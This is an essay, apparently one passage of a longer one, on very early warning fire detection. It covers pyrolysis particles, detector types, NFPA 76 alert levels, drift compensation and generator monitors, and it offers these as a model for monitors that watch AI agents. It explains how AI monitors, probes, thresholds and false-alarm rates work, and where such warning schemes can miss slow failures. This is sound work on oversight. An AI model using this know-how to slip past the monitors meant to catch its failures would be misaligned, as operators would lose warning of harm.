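# Smoke Detection Before Ignition as a Model for Early Warning of AI Failures

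## What a smoke detector senses before there is a flame

Smoke detection before ignition, which the fire protection trade calls very early warning fire detection, finds overheated material by the particles it gives off before it burns. The detectors are much more sensitive than household smoke detectors. Telecommunications companies use them widely, largely because smoke threatens their equipment more than fire does. Several American nuclear power plants have also installed them, some as early as the mid-1990s. *Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for Very Early Warning Fire Detection* (Taylor, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long test programme on these detectors.

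People who run AI systems would like a similar measurable warning of failure while the system still seems to be working. It is much less certain than with fire that such signs exist or come early enough to be useful. Fire is a good place to start because the physics is fairly well understood and engineers have had decades to learn what goes wrong in practice.

### From a loose screw to a flame

An electrical fire can start when a screw terminal works loose in a metal cabinet full of relays and wiring. VTT (1999), the Technical Research Centre of Finland, found in several databases that defective cables and loose connections were the most common causes of electrical ignition. Resistance at the loose contact produces heat, which the copper carries along under the insulation. For a while the wire gives off only heat, a phase fire engineers call preheating.

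PVC cable normally runs at 70 to 90 °C. Above that range, the plasticizers, the oily additives that keep PVC flexible, evaporate faster. The vapour may build up in a closed cabinet, according to *Detection of Semi-volatile Plasticizers as a Signature of Early Electrical Fire*. With more heat, the insulation breaks down into simpler compounds without flame, a process called pyrolysis. Some of the vapour condenses into droplets, forming an aerosol (solid or liquid particles suspended in air) inside the cabinet.

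The temperature at which a material begins to release very fine particles varies a lot. *Fire Detection* (1974), a National Bureau of Standards review by Richard Custer and Richard Bright, lists 142 °C for PVC insulation, 158 °C for pine board, 257 °C for paper and 373 °C for polystyrene. Visible smoke usually starts several hundred degrees higher.

In *Very Early Warning Fire Detection of Incipient Sources in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Taylor and Cleary attached insulated wires to a copper block with a 500-watt heater inside, put the block in a cabinet, and raised its temperature steadily to 485 °C. The fastest runs took fifteen minutes and the slowest took four hours. In a fifteen-minute run with polyethylene-insulated wire, an instrument near the cabinet ceiling detected mostly the room's ordinary aerosol for the first 500 seconds. Then the mass of particles in the air began to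 climb, and from that point the instrument detected mainly pyrolysis particles. Assuming a steady rise in temperature, the block would have been at roughly 280 °C by then. This figure can't be compared directly with the 142 °C for PVC, because the plastic is different and the block is hotter than most of the insulation. Still, a wire may well shed particles for some time before anyone could distinguish them from those already in the room.

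After pyrolysis, some materials smoulder. They burn slowly without flame as oxygen reacts directly with the hot surface, and the heat from this reaction keeps it going. Many of the plastics in an electrical cabinet can't sustain smouldering. They go from pyrolysis to flame if enough flammable vapour collects where something can ignite it, and a live cabinet has many possible ignition sources.

Taylor, Cooper and colleagues define ignition as the point where self-sustained flaming begins, so their incipient stage includes everything earlier, from preheating through pyrolysis to any smouldering. Some researchers count the start of smouldering as ignition, which shortens the incipient stage. One common definition in fire protection handbooks calls a fire incipient if a person could put it out with portable equipment. By that definition, as Taylor and colleagues point out, nearly every nuclear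 plant fire has been incipient. The choice of definition matters for any claim about early warning, because the amount of warning a detector gives depends on the endpoint used to measure it.

Published figures for the size of the particles disagree. The usual handbook figure for the earliest pyrolysis particles is 0.5 to 1 nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which is about the size of a small molecule. The 1974 review by the National Bureau of Standards gives that figure in one chapter and 5 to 20 nanometres in another. Measured values are far larger. *Smoke Characterization and Feasibility of the Moment Method for Spacecraft Fire Detection* (Meyer, Mulholland and colleagues, 2015) reports tests in which spacecraft materials were overheated without igniting. Typical diameters for fresh smoke were 139 nanometres from Kapton (a heat-resistant plastic), 171 from cotton lamp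 wick and 257 from silicone rubber. *Moment Method for Obtaining Particle Size* (Cleary, Weinert and Mulholland, 2017) reports peak mean diameters of 200 to 750 nanometres for a set of smouldering and pyrolysis smokes. Perhaps the handbook figure describes particles at the instant they form, before they collide and stick together. The measurements are the better guide to what reaches a detector.

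An average particle size can also mislead. In NASA's *Smoke Aerosol Measurement Experiment* (2025), the silicone smoke particles had a mean diameter of 227 nanometres, yet almost half of the smoke's mass was in particles larger than 1,000. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so one particle of 1,000 nanometres weighs as much as a thousand particles of 100, and a smoke can consist mostly of fine particles by count while much of its weight is in coarse ones. Flames change the mix of sizes again. *PVC Sheathed Electrical Cable Fire Smoke Toxicity* reports that the particles from burning PVC cable were most numerous at about 10 and 100 nanometres.

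Even without a fire nearby, a cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds several thousand very fine particles in the countryside and several hundred thousand in an industrial area. Near a burning match, the count is around ten million. In one test, burning a sheet's worth of bond paper (2.8 grams) in a small room raised the count throughout the room to a maximum of 1.3 million per cubic centimetre.

### Three ways to detect an aerosol

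In an ionization detector, a speck of radioactive material, usually americium-241, emits alpha particles into a small chamber, where they knock electrons off air molecules. Those molecules become positive ions, and the freed electrons attach to other molecules to form negative ions. Two electrodes with a voltage between them attract the ions, so a tiny, steady current flows. When smoke drifts in, ions stick to the smoke particles. A smoke particle is far heavier than an ion, so the pair moves thousands of times more slowly, and the air flowing through the chamber carries it out before it reaches an electrode. The current drops, which triggers the alarm.

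Most smoke detectors sold as "photoelectric" work by light scattering. They have a small lamp and a light sensor set at an angle, so that the lamp's light normally misses the sensor. Smoke particles in the beam scatter some of the light onto the sensor. More smoke scatters more light, and the alarm sounds when the light reaching the sensor exceeds a set level.

The cloud chamber uses water to make tiny particles detectable. A pump draws in a sample of air, and a humidifier brings it close to 100 percent humidity. A sudden drop in pressure then pushes the humidity past saturation. Water condenses on whatever particles are present, forming one droplet per particle, and the droplets quickly grow big enough to scatter light. The scattered light therefore gives a count of the particles, almost regardless of their original size.

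Cloud chambers and the more sensitive light-scattering units are usually part of aspirating systems, which draw air through a network of pipes with small sampling holes to one central detector. An aspirating system doesn't rely on warm smoke rising to the ceiling, which is useful when the source is too weak to produce much of a plume. The drawback is that smoke entering through one hole is diluted by clean air from the others.

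How strongly each type responds depends on particle size, and here the differences are large. The basic account is in the National Bureau of Standards' *Smoke Detector Design and Smoke Properties* (1978), by Richard Bukowski and George Mulholland. Write N for the number of particles in a given volume and d for their diameter:

| Detector | Signal at low smoke concentrations |
| --- | --- |
| Ionization | roughly N × d |
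| Light scattering, particles much smaller than the wavelength | roughly N × d⁶ |
| Light scattering, particles several wavelengths across | roughly N × d² |
| Cloud chamber | roughly N |

Light-scattering detectors respond weakly to very small particles because the light such a particle scatters is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter. A particle half as wide scatters one sixty-fourth as much light. In the 1978 work, one light-scattering detector with an infrared lamp did not respond to particles of 100 nanometres or less. The ionization detector was more sensitive than the light-scattering detector to particles smaller than about 300 nanometres, and less sensitive to larger ones.

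Smoke also changes as it travels. Particles collide and merge, so their number falls and their size grows. If their diameter doubles while the total mass stays the same, each particle has eight times the volume, so only an eighth as many remain. The ionization signal then falls to a quarter, and the light-scattering signal rises eightfold if the particles are still small. The changes are smaller in real smoke because its particles are of many sizes, but they go in the same direction. In one test chamber, over eight minutes of ageing, the ionization detector's response fell by about 25 percent and the light-scattering detector's rose by about 10 percent, while the amount of light the smoke blocked hardly changed.

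One smoke detector can miss smoke that triggers another right next to it. The International Space Station has a light-scattering detector that is most sensitive to particles above 1,000 nanometres. When researchers exposed it to smoke from overheated materials, it easily detected the large particles from cellulose, silicone and a polyurethane foam, but it often missed the smoke from Teflon and Kapton. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes Marit Meyer of NASA calling this "a big concern", because electronics contain a lot of both materials and are the most likely source of a fire in space. The older ionization detector from the space shuttle did only slightly better on Teflon smoke.

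The same thing happens on the ground. Of the wires Taylor and Cleary kept for their larger tests, PVC insulation gave the smallest particles and a synthetic rubber called CSPE gave the largest. One make of aspirating detector responded first to the PVC and polyethylene wires, while another responded first to the CSPE. Among the ordinary ceiling-type detectors, the light-scattering model responded to CSPE sooner than the ionization model, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

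Textbooks recommend ionization detectors for flaming fires and light-scattering detectors for smouldering ones. This advice is sound, but it is less useful for the pre-flame stage, because a maintenance engineer does not know in advance which component will overheat or how old the smoke will be when it reaches the detector.

The trade measures sensitivity by none of these signals. It uses obscuration, the percentage of light that smoke blocks over a given length. If a beam enters the smoke with intensity I₀ and leaves it with intensity I after a path of length L, then

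I = I₀ × e^(−κCL)

where C is the mass of smoke per volume of air and κ expresses how well that particular smoke blocks light. The obscuration per metre, with L in metres, is 100 × (1 − (I/I₀)^(1/L)). A smoke that dims a beam by 10 percent over five metres has an obscuration of about 2.1 percent per metre. This is a convenient common unit but it isn't a neutral one. Gram for gram, the sooty smoke of burning heptane blocks more than twice as much light as the smoke of a smouldering lamp wick, and a fine pyrolysis aerosol may block very little. Taylor and Cleary could not set their cloud chamber in units of obscuration at all. They used the manufacturer's recommended setting, about a million particles per cubic centimetre at the sampling hole.

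### When a change counts as a warning

Custer and Bright called any change a fire makes to its surroundings a "fire signature". Signatures include aerosols, heat, light and gases. A signature is useful for detection only if the change is larger than the background, which is the normal level and variation of the same quantity when there is no fire. Other things being equal, they preferred the signature with the highest ratio of signal to background in the earliest period of the fire. They also wanted it to occur only with fire, and across many fuels. Hydrogen chloride gas does not meet the last requirement, because burning PVC produces it but burning wood does not.

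It is hard to detect a fire early and also avoid false alarms. Flames flicker about 1.5 to 15 times a second, and sunlight and lamps mostly don't, so a detector tuned to flicker gets a clear signal with very little background. But it can't detect a fire before there is a flame. The earliest sign that Custer and Bright knew of is the fine aerosol produced by pyrolysis, which resembles many harmless things, such as cooking fumes, cigarette smoke and car exhaust.

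In 1974 the National Bureau of Standards described a particle counter that could detect a change of 100 particles against a background of about 150,000 per cubic centimetre. It responded to half an inch of PVC wire insulation heated to 300 °C. Even then, the obstacle was the changing background rather than sensitivity, because lighting a cigarette changes the background by much more than 100 particles. A British survey from the same period counted eleven false calls for every real one, across all types of automatic detection including sprinkler alarms. About a quarter of the false calls came from surrounding conditions such as stray heat and smoke, moisture and draughts. Fire engineers call an alarm set off by something real but harmless a nuisance alarm.

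A detector's design therefore depends heavily on knowing the normal level of particles in the air around it. A setting of a million particles per cubic centimetre is hundreds of times the normal count in country air but only a few times the count in an industrial area. On a spacecraft, large dust particles never settle, so the air holds more of them, and Meyer and colleagues argue that engineers need to measure that dust before they design the next detector. In a coal or metal mine, diesel exhaust can cause false alarms. *The use of light scattering and ion chamber responses for the detection of fires in diesel contaminated atmospheres* reports that, for the same mass of particles, ionization chambers responded most to diesel exhaust and least to smouldering smoke, while light scattering gave the reverse order. Either signal alone is ambiguous, but together they can distinguish a smouldering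 fire from the exhaust of a passing truck. Telecommunications engineers have a standard for where to put the alert level once the background is known.

Even a detector that responds only to real smoke will sometimes give an alert when no fire follows, because many overheating events never become fires. The insulation may pyrolyse without releasing enough vapour to burn, the vapour may collect where nothing can ignite it, or the fault may ease off. In these cases the detector is right to respond to the smoke, but the alert is wrong as a prediction of fire. The alert may still be useful, since a component that overheats without burning can fail and take a plant out of service. If a technician responds by cutting the power, nobody will know whether a fire would have followed, which makes it hard to judge how good the detector is.

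A precursor here is a measurable change that tends to come before a failure but is not itself the failure. "Tends to" is essential to the definition. Pyrolysis particles are a precursor of fire in this sense. Flicker is a fire signature but not a precursor of flaming, because when a flame flickers, the failure has already happened.

### The same idea in an AI system

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It adds that token to the text so far and then predicts another, so a page of output takes several hundred steps. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the code, edit a file, run the tests and use the result to decide what to try next.

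To produce each token, the model computes many internal numbers, called activations. Whoever runs the model can record them, but a customer who rents it over the internet usually can't. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations, such as whether the model is treating a statement as true. A monitor is a program that watches an AI system as it runs and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The score may come from a probe, the text alone, or a simple count of repeated actions. The monitor serves as the smoke detector, and its designer must also choose what to measure.

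Researchers often grade monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold. This makes it useful for comparing monitors, but it also means an operator can't use it to work out how many alarms to expect. That requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy cases that raise an alarm, and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that fail. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 fail, and a monitor catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of only 5 percent. It will also raise an alarm on about 50 of the 990 healthy runs, so more than five in six of its alarms will be false.

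A warning before a failure is useful to someone running an AI service when a check on the finished output would come too late. The service can discard a bad summary and try again with a little more computing time. But if it shows text to the user as the model writes it, it can't take back a harmful answer that the user has already read. An agent may delete files or send an email, and a long task may run for hours after it has gone wrong, at the operator's expense. With an earlier warning, the operator could pause the run, hand it to a person or restart it from the last good step. How much of this is possible depends on the lead time, which is the time or the number of steps or tokens between the first alarm and the failure. Some researchers measure to the start of the failure and others to its end, and this choice can make a monitor look better than it is, just as the definition of ignition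 can for a smoke detector.

Four questions apply to an overheating wire and to an AI system alike.

1. **Is there a stage before the failure?** For other systems than fires, the incipient stage is the period between the start of a fault and the failure it leads to. Even some electrical fires lack one long enough to use.
2. **Does it produce something measurable?** The answer depends on the instrument as well as on the fault, as the Teflon smoke on the space station showed.
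3. **Does that stand out from the background?** This takes data from healthy systems under ordinary conditions, in all their variety. A collection of failures isn't enough.
4. **Does it come early enough to act on?** Ten minutes is plenty if a technician is in the next room and has authority to cut the power. It is very little if she first has to drive to the site and work out which of forty cabinets is warm.

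## Telecommunications rooms: how the alert level is set

A very early warning detector needs an alert level low enough to pick up a few overheated wires but high enough that the building's ordinary air doesn't trigger an alert. The American telephone industry has a written standard for this, NFPA 76, named after the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the main US fire codes. According to Taylor and colleagues, it is the only US consensus standard for these systems, so most of the nuclear plants that use them refer to it.

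### Why telephone exchanges sample the air

The industry wrote NFPA 76 after a run of severe fires in telephone exchanges. One began on 8 May 1988 in Illinois Bell's exchange at Hinsdale, near Chicago, which handled more than 3.5 million calls a day. A remote centre received fire and power-failure alarms, but the building was not staffed round the clock, and a technician took nearly an hour to get there. By then the fire had knocked out so much of the region's telephone service that the technician had to drive to the fire station for help. Nobody could phone the power company either, so firefighters spent two hours removing fuses by hand. The fire lasted more than six hours, and full service was not restored for nearly two weeks.

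The Hinsdale exchange had some detection, since an alarm did go out. But when the response takes an hour, an alarm triggered only by a well-developed fire comes too late.

In draft revisions to the standard, NFPA (2022) describes the typical switching-room fire as a slow electrical burn with little or no flame and a lot of smoke. Such a fire suits early detection because it probably has a usable incipient stage that produces measurable smoke. The smoke also carries acid gases and soot, which damage circuits. Because these rooms carry emergency calls, the draft allows staff to power down selected equipment only after someone has investigated. It also notes that companies now concentrate so much service in each machine that a fire confined to a single chassis can cause a serious outage.

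The equipment gives off a lot of heat, so the rooms need a heavy flow of cooling air, which dilutes the smoke and makes it harder to detect. Rows of enclosures also obstruct the smoke's path to the ceiling. Because an aspirating system draws in its own air, installers can put the sampling holes where the smoke is likely to go. They may run the pipe along the ceiling, across the grille where air returns to the cooling plant, or into the cabinets. British Standard 6266, a code of practice for electronic equipment rooms, recommends one hole for about every 25 square metres of ceiling, but one for every 0.4 square metres of return grille. The hole should go where the air leaves a ventilated cabinet, or within the top tenth of a sealed one.

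### The levels in NFPA 76

Taylor and colleagues report that NFPA 76 requires an alert at 0.2 percent obscuration per foot and an alarm at 1.0 percent per foot. Both levels apply at each sampling hole and are measured above the room's normal background level. Air from the farthest hole must reach the sensor within 60 seconds, half the time the general US fire alarm code allows. Each hole may cover at most 200 square feet.

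Each foot of smoke blocks the same share of the light that reaches it, so even a small percentage per foot adds up across a room. If smoke filled the room evenly, a beam crossing ten metres of it would lose the following:

| Setting | Percent per foot | Percent per metre | Light lost over 10 metres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFPA 76 alert | 0.2 | 0.65 | 6% |
| NFPA 76 alarm | 1.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
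| Ordinary ceiling detector | 1 to 2 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 28 to 48% |

The figures for ordinary detectors are Taylor and Cleary's nominal ones. By these figures, the NFPA 76 alarm is no more sensitive than a good ordinary detector, so most of the extra warning has to come from the alert. Drawing in the air may bring little or no advantage in a cabinet with hardly any airflow. Taylor and colleagues think the main benefit of an aspirating detector is that users can set it to alert at much lower levels. The usual laboratory test of detector sensitivity covers 0.5 to 4.0 percent per foot, so even the standard's alert level is below that range.

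At several of the nuclear plants, an alert in the control room sends an operator and a technician to the cabinets, and an alarm brings the fire brigade. After an alert, the operator looks and sniffs for the source while the technician searches with a portable detector. Because this investigation is short, users can set the alert level low enough that some investigations will find nothing, which they could not do for long if every alert brought the fire brigade.

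These levels come from a 2016 account. The current edition of NFPA's *Standard for the Fire Protection of Telecommunications Facilities* came out in December 2023. The committee's first draft for that edition proposed no change to the section that contains the levels, so they are probably still in force, although a later draft could have altered them. The first draft did change where detection is required. Battery rooms would need an "early warning" system, a less demanding grade, and small facilities would explicitly need none.

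### From the hole to the sensor

NFPA 76 specifies the alert level at the sampling hole, but a technician has to set the level at the sensor, after air from other holes may have diluted the smoke. If a 2,000-square-foot room has one pipe with ten holes, each admitting a tenth of the air, smoke that enters only one hole mixes with clean air from the other nine and reaches the sensor at a tenth of its original concentration.

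In the formula for light loss, the product κC (blocking power times concentration) also falls to a tenth. An obscuration of 1.0 percent per foot corresponds to κC = 0.01005 per foot. A tenth of that gives an obscuration of 0.1005 percent per foot, so dividing the percentage by ten is close enough at such low levels. The sensor must trip at 0.1 percent per foot to give an alarm at 1.0 percent, and at 0.02 percent to give an alert at 0.2 percent.

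Much of the literature quotes the sensitivity of the sensor itself. A sensor rated at 0.02 percent per foot only just meets the standard when it has ten holes, even though it is far more sensitive than an ordinary detector, which is rated at 1 or 2 percent.

Dilution matters less once the smoke spreads. If smoke enters three of the ten holes, about 0.07 percent at each trips the same alert. Engineers call this cumulative sampling. It is hard to predict for a particular room, so the standard sets a minimum for each hole separately.

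### Commissioning, from recording to approval

Before anyone relies on the system, the detector records the particles in the room's air, and most manufacturers recommend doing this for at least two weeks. NASA's Goddard centre in Maryland, which has more than 100 of these systems, allows 30 days, and some users take as many as 90. The record shows how much the signal varies when nothing is wrong, such as when the ventilation changes or cleaners and maintenance workers come and go.

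The record covers only the conditions that occurred while the detector was recording. Canadian nuclear plants typically recorded for two weeks. In the summer after installation, heavy smog and wildfires in a neighbouring province raised the background and caused a series of nuisance alarms. A longer recording would have helped only if it had included a similar summer. Setting a language-model monitor's threshold from a sample of healthy runs has the same limitation.

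The installers then choose the lowest levels that the normal background will seldom reach. In the last series of the nuclear tests, a cloud chamber manufacturer started from its usual setting for the application and checked that the background stayed below a certain reading. One American plant used the manufacturer's preset marks, with the alert at 30 percent of the detector's range and the alarm at 50 percent. Those marks have no fixed equivalent in percent per foot, so a cloud chamber's owner depends heavily on the manufacturer's experience in similar rooms.

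An alert level set a fixed amount above the average background is more sensitive when the background is high. Suppose the signal at a hole averages 0.05 percent per foot, but falls to 0.01 at night and rises to 0.09 by day. An alert set 0.2 above the average trips at 0.25. Smoke then has to add 0.24 percent per foot at night but only 0.16 by day, when the most people are around to disturb the air.

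Next, a technician tests the system with smoke. In the NFPA 76 version, the technician connects a test wire to a power supply that can deliver up to 30 amperes at up to 18 volts. The current overheats the wire and produces a small, repeatable amount of visible smoke, like that of an early equipment fire. A second version uses chemicals. Both versions check that the whole system responds, but they don't calibrate the sensor. UL Solutions (2024) notes that the 2024 edition of NFPA 75, the standard for computer rooms, has a new annex based on these tests. At the nuclear plants, the installers also timed how long air took to reach the sensor, then restricted the airflow and simulated power and battery faults to see whether the control panel reported them.

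After commissioning, changing an alert level requires formal approval. The American plants require an engineering evaluation. The Canadian plants require a design change and the consent of both the design engineer and the system engineer. They have a separate procedure for temporary changes during smog or wildfires. These rules are worthwhile because lowering the sensitivity is the easiest way to stop nuisance alarms, and the harm goes unnoticed until there is a fire. At one American plant, one of ten systems gave many more alerts than the others in similar cabinets, and the engineers made it less sensitive after an evaluation.

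### What a low alert level costs

Many harmless things produce enough particles to trip a very early warning detector. At the American plants, welding, grinding, a floor buffer and burnt popcorn all set off detectors. The Canadian plants had nuisance alarms from charcoal dust, floor-stripping fumes and nitrogen purging. Users in the United States told Taylor and colleagues that the detectors had worked as designed, since the particles were real, but they still planned to turn the system off during work that produces particles.

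The detector can be turned off for hot work (welding, cutting and grinding) because that work is scheduled. A fire watch, a person who stays to look for signs of fire, takes the detector's place. This prevents the nuisance alarms, but it leaves the area without its most sensitive detector during work that can start a fire. Someone also has to turn the system back on afterwards. At the Canadian plants, the most common cause of nuisance alarms was work for which nobody had bypassed the system.

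Smog can last for weeks, and a plant can't post fire watches in every room for that long. Temporarily raising the thresholds stops the alarms, but an overheating wire must then produce more smoke to trigger one. Dust from a floor buffer is a much smaller problem if it reaches only the alert level, because someone walks over, sees the cleaner and leaves. If the only threshold were 0.2 percent, the same dust would bring out the fire brigade. Raising it to 1.0 percent might prevent that, but would also remove most of the early warning.

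Goddard reported fewer nuisance alarms than with ordinary ceiling detectors. Part of the improvement probably came from setting its systems to the equivalent of 3 percent per foot at the holes, fifteen times the NFPA 76 alert level. Goddard also made one system less sensitive after that system detected smoke from an overheated circuit board, which is fairly common where people assemble instruments. In a telephone exchange, the detector is there to find that kind of smoke.

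Taylor and Cleary describe these detectors as very effective in telecommunications buildings, but they don't report how many fires the detectors caught or how many alerts were false. Without those counts, it is hard to judge whether 0.2 percent is the best alert level or just a workable one.

Manufacturers of household smoke alarms face a harder version of this problem, because they can't record the background in every customer's kitchen. The US household standard, UL 217, now includes a laboratory test with cooking smoke, which dates from 2015. ULSE's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* describes how a technician mounts the alarm 10 feet from an electric range and broils frozen hamburger patties at full power. The alarm fails if it sounds before the smoke reaches a set obscuration. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) explain that the test's designers chose hamburgers to represent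 cooking smoke in general, but an alarm that passes may still respond to some other food.

The same edition of UL 217 introduced tests with flaming and smouldering polyurethane foam. The panel behind the standard wanted every alarm to respond well to both kinds of fire, but worried that this would make alarms too sensitive. According to NIST, it added the cooking test as a counterbalance. NIST tested 270 alarms of 45 models then on sale and concluded that none of the models would meet the new requirements. UL, which publishes the standard, postponed the effective date to June 2022 (NFPA, 2021), and a later notice from the certification company Intertek gives June 2024.

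### How the detector itself fails

Even with well-chosen levels, a detector's sensitivity changes as it gets dirty. Dust inside the sensing chamber reflects extra light onto the sensor, which makes a light-scattering detector more sensitive and causes nuisance alarms. A film of dust on the optics blocks some of the light, so the detector needs more smoke before it responds. Filters keep out the larger particles, and some manufacturers use very finely filtered air to shield the optics, but filters fill up and need replacing.

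Most smoke detectors have software that corrects for this drift by tracking gradual changes in the signal and subtracting them. But a slowly developing fire also changes the signal gradually. Taylor and colleagues ask for evidence that drift compensation and similar adjustments do not compromise early detection.

A simple model shows how a fire could slip through. Suppose the software keeps a running average of the signal with a time constant τ, and the alert trips when the signal exceeds that average by T. If smoke raises the signal at a steady rate r, then after time t the gap between the signal and the average is

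gap = r × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

If smoke rises at a steady rate r and the detector's baseline follows with time constant τ, the gap between the reading and the baseline never exceeds r × τ. If that product is smaller than the alert threshold T, the alert will not trip, however thick the smoke becomes. Suppose the time constant is 24 hours and the threshold is 0.2 percent per foot. A fault whose smoke climbs to 1.0 percent per foot in four hours trips the alert after about 49 minutes, only a minute later than with a fixed baseline. If the smoke takes a week to reach the same level, the gap stays below 0.15 percent per foot and the alert does not trip, even though the smoke reaches five times the threshold. Real products use their own algorithms, but any method that subtracts slow changes will also subtract the smoke from a slow enough fire.

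Blockages in the sampling pipes can also go unnoticed. A detector reports a fault when the airflow leaves its permitted range, but one blocked hole usually changes the total flow too little to trigger a warning. In a test by Daniel Gottuk and a colleague, the system gave no low-flow warning until a sampling line had lost 76 percent of its flow. On a line with ten equal holes, at least seven could be blocked without a warning. European rules have since reduced the permitted change in airflow from 50 percent to 20 percent, but one blocked hole in ten would still go undetected.

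A blocked hole matters more inside a cabinet, where it may be the only one, than on an open ceiling, where the neighbouring holes draw more air and may catch the smoke. At the Canadian plants, balls of dust collected in the pipes. Compressed air, the manufacturer's recommended remedy, did not always clear them, so staff pushed cleaning balls through the pipes. A cracked or disconnected pipe lets in air from the wrong place and dilutes the sample further.

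One aspirating unit can cover up to 20,000 square feet, so a single breakdown can leave a large area without very early warning. One American plant lost its system for 27 days in 2002 while it waited for a replacement panel from abroad. In 2007 it lost the system for another 20 days. The plant had a spare panel on site this time, but it was faulty, and the original turned out to need only a new battery. In a German plant, the emergency power supply to a fire detection system failed, and the system ran on its backup battery until the battery ran out. Operators discovered some time later that parts of the plant had no detection.

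At another American plant, the installation instructions left out opening the sampling ports, so the system did not work when it entered service. Because of the cabinet layout, the acceptance test did not include smoke at every port, and the mistake went unnoticed until plant staff found it during a periodic test. Taylor and colleagues recommend checking that every port is open, especially inside cabinets. This can be slow, and Canadian users warned that reaching individual holes among sensitive equipment may itself create a safety risk.

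## Power generators: an alarm that operators learned to ignore

Smoke is easier to detect inside a large power station generator than in a telephone exchange, where the air already holds thousands of particles per cubic centimetre. The generator runs in a sealed casing filled with hydrogen to cool it, and the gas should contain almost no very fine particles unless something overheats. In the 1960s, engineers at General Electric (GE) began building a detector to monitor this gas. According to Carson, Barton and Echeverria (1973), in *Immediate Warning of Local Overheating in Electric Machines*, it gave a definite signal from a hot spot of one square inch. Many owners still ignored its alarms for years.

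### Watching the hydrogen

A generator's rotor is an electromagnet that spins inside a fixed part called the stator, whose core is a stack of thin, insulation-coated steel sheets. If damage lets neighbouring sheets touch, current flows between them and can heat the steel enough to melt it. Ordinary temperature sensors are poor at detecting this. Maughan (2014), in *Maintenance of Turbine-Driven Generators*, notes that sensors in the stator slots average over their surroundings and typically read 20 to 30 °C below the real temperature of the copper winding. A small hot spot elsewhere in the core may not register.

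Overheated paint and insulation release particles into the hydrogen, which a fan on the rotor circulates through the casing. A pipe carries some of the gas to the detector and back. *Ion chamber detector for submicron particles* (Skala, 1971) describes a detector similar to the household ionization detector, in which the current also falls when particles pick up ions. Thorium ionizes the gas in one section, and electrodes collect the ions in the next. Skala tested the detector by passing a slowly rising current through a plastic-coated metal strip in hydrogen for about 16 minutes. The ion current stayed near its maximum for the first four or five minutes, then dropped steadily as the coating gave off more particles.

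The power station version was first sold as the core monitor and later as the generator condition monitor. Technicians adjust it so that clean gas reads 80 percent of full scale, and it raises an alarm when the reading falls below 50 percent. Fine particles in the gas lower the reading, but Maughan, in *Generator condition monitor critical to avoiding catastrophic loss*, lists three other possible causes: a weaker gas flow, a faulty chamber and faulty electronics. To rule these out, a valve sends the sample through a filter that removes the particles. If the reading returns to 80 percent, particles caused the fall.

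### How early the particles appear

*Operational performance of generator condition monitors* (Braun and Brown, 1990) describes how Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, tested the monitor in a working 550-megawatt generator. The utility coated small 100-watt resistors with insulating paints and varnishes, mounted them inside the machine and overheated them. The monitor typically responded within two minutes, even to hot spots of 10 square centimetres. The particles were gone two to three minutes after the overheating stopped.

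That is fast, but the quick decay means a genuine alarm can clear before anyone investigates. Maughan describes a large generator with a recently rebuilt rotor whose monitor gave an alarm for five to ten minutes and then returned to normal. Shortly afterwards, heavy vibration forced the operators to take the machine out of service. Two turns of a coil had shorted together, and the heat had produced the particles and then bent the rotor.

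The resistor test is also a poor guide to how long a real fault develops before the alarm, because its heat source was directly under an exposed coating, while the copper in a winding lies beneath thick insulation. Hickam's *Detection of incipient faults in hydrogen-cooled generators*, a patent from GE's rival Westinghouse, cites tests in which the copper had to reach 600 °C before the insulation's surface gave off particles. Hickam adds that the particles can stop coming if the temperature holds steady, so the alarm could stop while the fault persists. He had a reason to stress these flaws, because he was promoting a different method, which measures how much oxygen the hot parts remove from the traces of air in the hydrogen, but the problem with thick insulation is hard to dispute.

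To detect overheating in the steel core earlier, General Electric added coatings that decompose at lower temperatures. According to its *Heated ion chamber detector for a dynamoelectric machine*, a normal coating on the steel sheets starts to give off particles at around 250 °C, when damage may already be under way, while special coatings on top of it do so abruptly at 165 to 190 °C. Later monitors came with six chemical tags for different parts of the machine, so a laboratory could tell from a gas sample roughly where the overheating was.

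Some faults produce no useful particles until very late, whatever coating is used. Maughan's *Options for monitoring generator condition and their limitations* lists cracks in the rotor's steel and small water leaks among the serious faults that monitors can barely detect, if at all.

### Why owners stopped responding

One of the first prototypes gave an alarm shortly after it was installed on a large generator. The people responsible ignored the alarm because the instrument was still unproven. Several days later the generator failed, and an inspection found severe overheating in the core. GE began selling the monitor and licensed a second manufacturer, Environment One. More than 1,000 of the early models went into service.

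The monitors gave many false alarms. Oil from the shaft seals got into the hydrogen as a fine mist, and ions stick to oil droplets much as they do to pyrolysis particles. Oil, rust and scale also fouled the pipes and the flow meter, which reduced the gas flow and lowered the reading. At first, an operator had to walk to the monitor, usually underneath the generator, to investigate an alarm. Pyrolysis particles disappear quickly, so the operator could arrive after a genuine alarm and find a normal reading.

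Diagnosing an alarm was expensive, and a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary shutdown. Staff lost confidence in the monitors and neglected their maintenance, which can only have made the fouling worse. According to *Generator condition monitor evolution and capability* (Maughan, 2007), ignoring the monitors became common industry practice, even though some of the alarms were valid. At least a few generators failed in service after their operators had ignored the alarm. People who have heard many false alarms respond less, or later, to the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

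*The Occurrence and Control of Interference from Oil Mist* (Carson, Barton and Gill, 1978), written by GE engineers, called the oil an "infrequent but vexing problem". Maughan, who worked at GE for 36 years before becoming a consultant, writes that oil contamination was plentiful. The two accounts can be reconciled, because even infrequent false alarms can be far more common than the failures the alarm is meant to detect.

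### Why most alarms can be false even with a good monitor

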